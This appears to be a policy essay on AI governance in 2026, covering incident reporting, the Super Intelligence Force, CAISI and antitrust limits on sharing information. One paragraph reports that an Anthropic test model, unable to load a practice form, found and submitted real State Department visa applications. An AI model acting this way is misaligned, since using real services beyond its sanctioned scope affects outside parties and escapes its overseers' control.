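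The accord is voluntary and says only that turning it into law may make sense "over time". However, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. If those standards are the same for every company, the audits will be easier to compare.

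On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Department of War and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

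The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. That period ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. But Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, writes that the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which would move the deadline to 12 February.

| | FSOC | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine heads of federal financial bodies and an insurance expert, with five non-voting members | Officials from intelligence, defense, consumer protection and other fields |
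| Legal basis | Dodd-Frank Act | The president's decision and a charter |
| Duration | Permanent | 120 days to deliver its report |
| Access to data | OFR can demand reports and issue subpoenas | No subpoena power of its own |
| Strongest power | Designate a company for stricter supervision | Advise the president |

Both groups rely heavily on what their members' agencies can do. Most of FSOC's members already supervise financial firms, so they bring examiners and regular reports to the council, but no member of the force runs an agency that routinely examines AI developers.

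Clayton knows the older model well because, as SEC chairman, he sat on FSOC when it released AIG and Prudential. He has said existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, and he rejects a pause in development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Super Intelligence Force's charter also warns against overregulation.

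### From a demand to an incentive

The force's work comes closest to system-wide supervision in incident reporting. One of the force's first cases began when an Anthropic test model couldn't load a practice version of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says models filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. None went through, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

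The force's leaders responded that they would not tolerate late notification. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Axios, they called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but did not name a penalty or a way to check compliance. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) explains that Michael is now designing a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A system that collected jailbreaks from every developer could check for similar reports, as Mehta wants his coordinator to do.

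Clayton said in October that the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). By the next month it was trying to persuade companies to report incidents voluntarily. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting.

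The case for limiting liability is reasonable, since a company that expects a lawsuit will ask its lawyers before it warns anyone, as developer A did in the invented exercise. But limiting liability also reduces what a company pays for a breach it caused. Barring the report from use in court, while leaving the company liable for the harm, would preserve more of its incentive to prevent breaches.

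The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate cases involving AI and to act as its main contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open an investigation, which will probably slow them down, according to the National Law Review (2026). The notices could reveal a pattern across companies, but the department's stated aims are to coordinate enforcement and protect American technology, not to measure the risk that AI companies pose together.

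### Experts without powers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for the federal government. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements. Mehta notes that the government redirected CAISI toward standards and innovation in 2025, and that it concentrates on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. He proposes that CAISI evaluate the reports his coordinator would receive, but CAISI has no mandate to require those reports or to enforce anything.

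The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) said that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A developer may hesitate to tell technical staff about a weakness that political officials could read about the same day, and foreign governments may give the center's results less weight.

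The UK AI Security Institute probably knows more than any other public body about how different developers' models compare. But no statute lets it demand access to a model or order a developer to fix one. A developer that disliked its last result could decline the next test, leaving the institute without current information about a company that might need attention.

Either institute could run a joint exercise if the developers agreed, but only a regulator with legal powers could require them to take part or to fix the problems the exercise uncovered.

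### Why pooling reports is difficult

Trade secrets are mostly an obstacle to sharing information. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose them without legal authority, but it doesn't stop an agency from comparing reports it lawfully holds. Warning other developers is harder, because if a supervisor tells four companies that a fifth has found a flaw in a particular piece of software, they may guess which company it is and learn something about how it builds its models.

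Security classification can prevent officials from sharing information about an incident. A report that explains how a model helped with a biological weapon may be too dangerous to circulate, and the force gives the main roles in incident reporting to intelligence and defense officials. If they classify a report, a state office or a developer's security team may have nobody allowed to read it. They could prepare an unclassified version that covers which safeguard failed and how to repair it but leaves out what the model produced. They would have to write it quickly, because a warning delayed by weeks of review would come too late for a jailbreak that was already spreading.

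Competition law matters more when developers talk to each other directly. The accord's signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow, or "pace", AI development. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, says the companies have asked for an antitrust exemption and calls the request dubious.

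Skepticism about a broad antitrust exemption seems justified. An agreement to delay new models could protect the leading companies from competition, whatever its effect on safety. Telling a rival about a stolen password or a faulty test environment is much less likely to do so. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. The companies could avoid most of the remaining antitrust risk by reporting separately to a public body, which would decide whom to warn.

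The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives firmer protection, including an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. The law covers ways of defeating security controls, which might include a method for getting past a model's safeguards but almost certainly wouldn't include results from a test of biological knowledge. The law was due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

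The EU AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so it applies to some developers in China. But China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer could therefore face conflicting orders from the EU and China.

Supervisors can test a model without the developer's help if it is available to download. CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, and could run the same jailbreaks on them and on American models to see whether they share a weakness. These tests would not show which suppliers DeepSeek uses or what its unreleased agents have done. A supervisor should therefore say which developers its figures leave out.

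### What could start now

The FTC may be the best place to start under current American law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions about their business and practices without accusing them of anything. It could send every leading American developer the same form, asking about its suppliers and how many test runs it has reviewed for incidents. The FTC usually sends such orders to nine companies or fewer, because a larger group triggers a separate federal paperwork review. The frontier developers would fit within that limit. The FTC's chair, Ferguson, is already one of the force's leaders.

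An FTC study of AI developers, based on compulsory orders, would supply the first map of their common exposures, but it would probably happen only once and might be slow. The FTC sent orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. Developers would also have a reason to answer as narrowly as they can, because the FTC enforces consumer law against them.

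Meanwhile, CAISI and the UK institute could ask developers for permission to test each newly reported jailbreak on all their models. California could check its incident reports for common causes before writing its yearly summary, and the European Commission could ask every provider the same questions about suppliers. California's cybersecurity center must produce a playbook for sharing information between the AI and cybersecurity communities by 1 January 2027, according to the state code on Counsel Stack. The playbook could standardize the names of suppliers and types of incident, which would make these comparisons easier.

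A regular supervisor would need a statute, because American developers can refuse a joint exercise or stop sending voluntary reports. No current arrangement clearly requires a testing company or cloud provider to tell a federal AI supervisor which developers share a fault. A law could require reports from suppliers as well as developers, protect those reports, make joint exercises compulsory and let the supervisor order several companies to fix a weakness they share.

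Crowell & Moring identify a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that covers internal risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. These provisions would strengthen the supervision of each developer but would not make anyone responsible for comparing developers.

The November 2026 elections improved the chances of some legislation. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. A bill they all supported would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Wiblin, who favors strong AI rules, thinks mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract that much support. Powers to require joint exercises or restrain several companies at once would be harder to pass.
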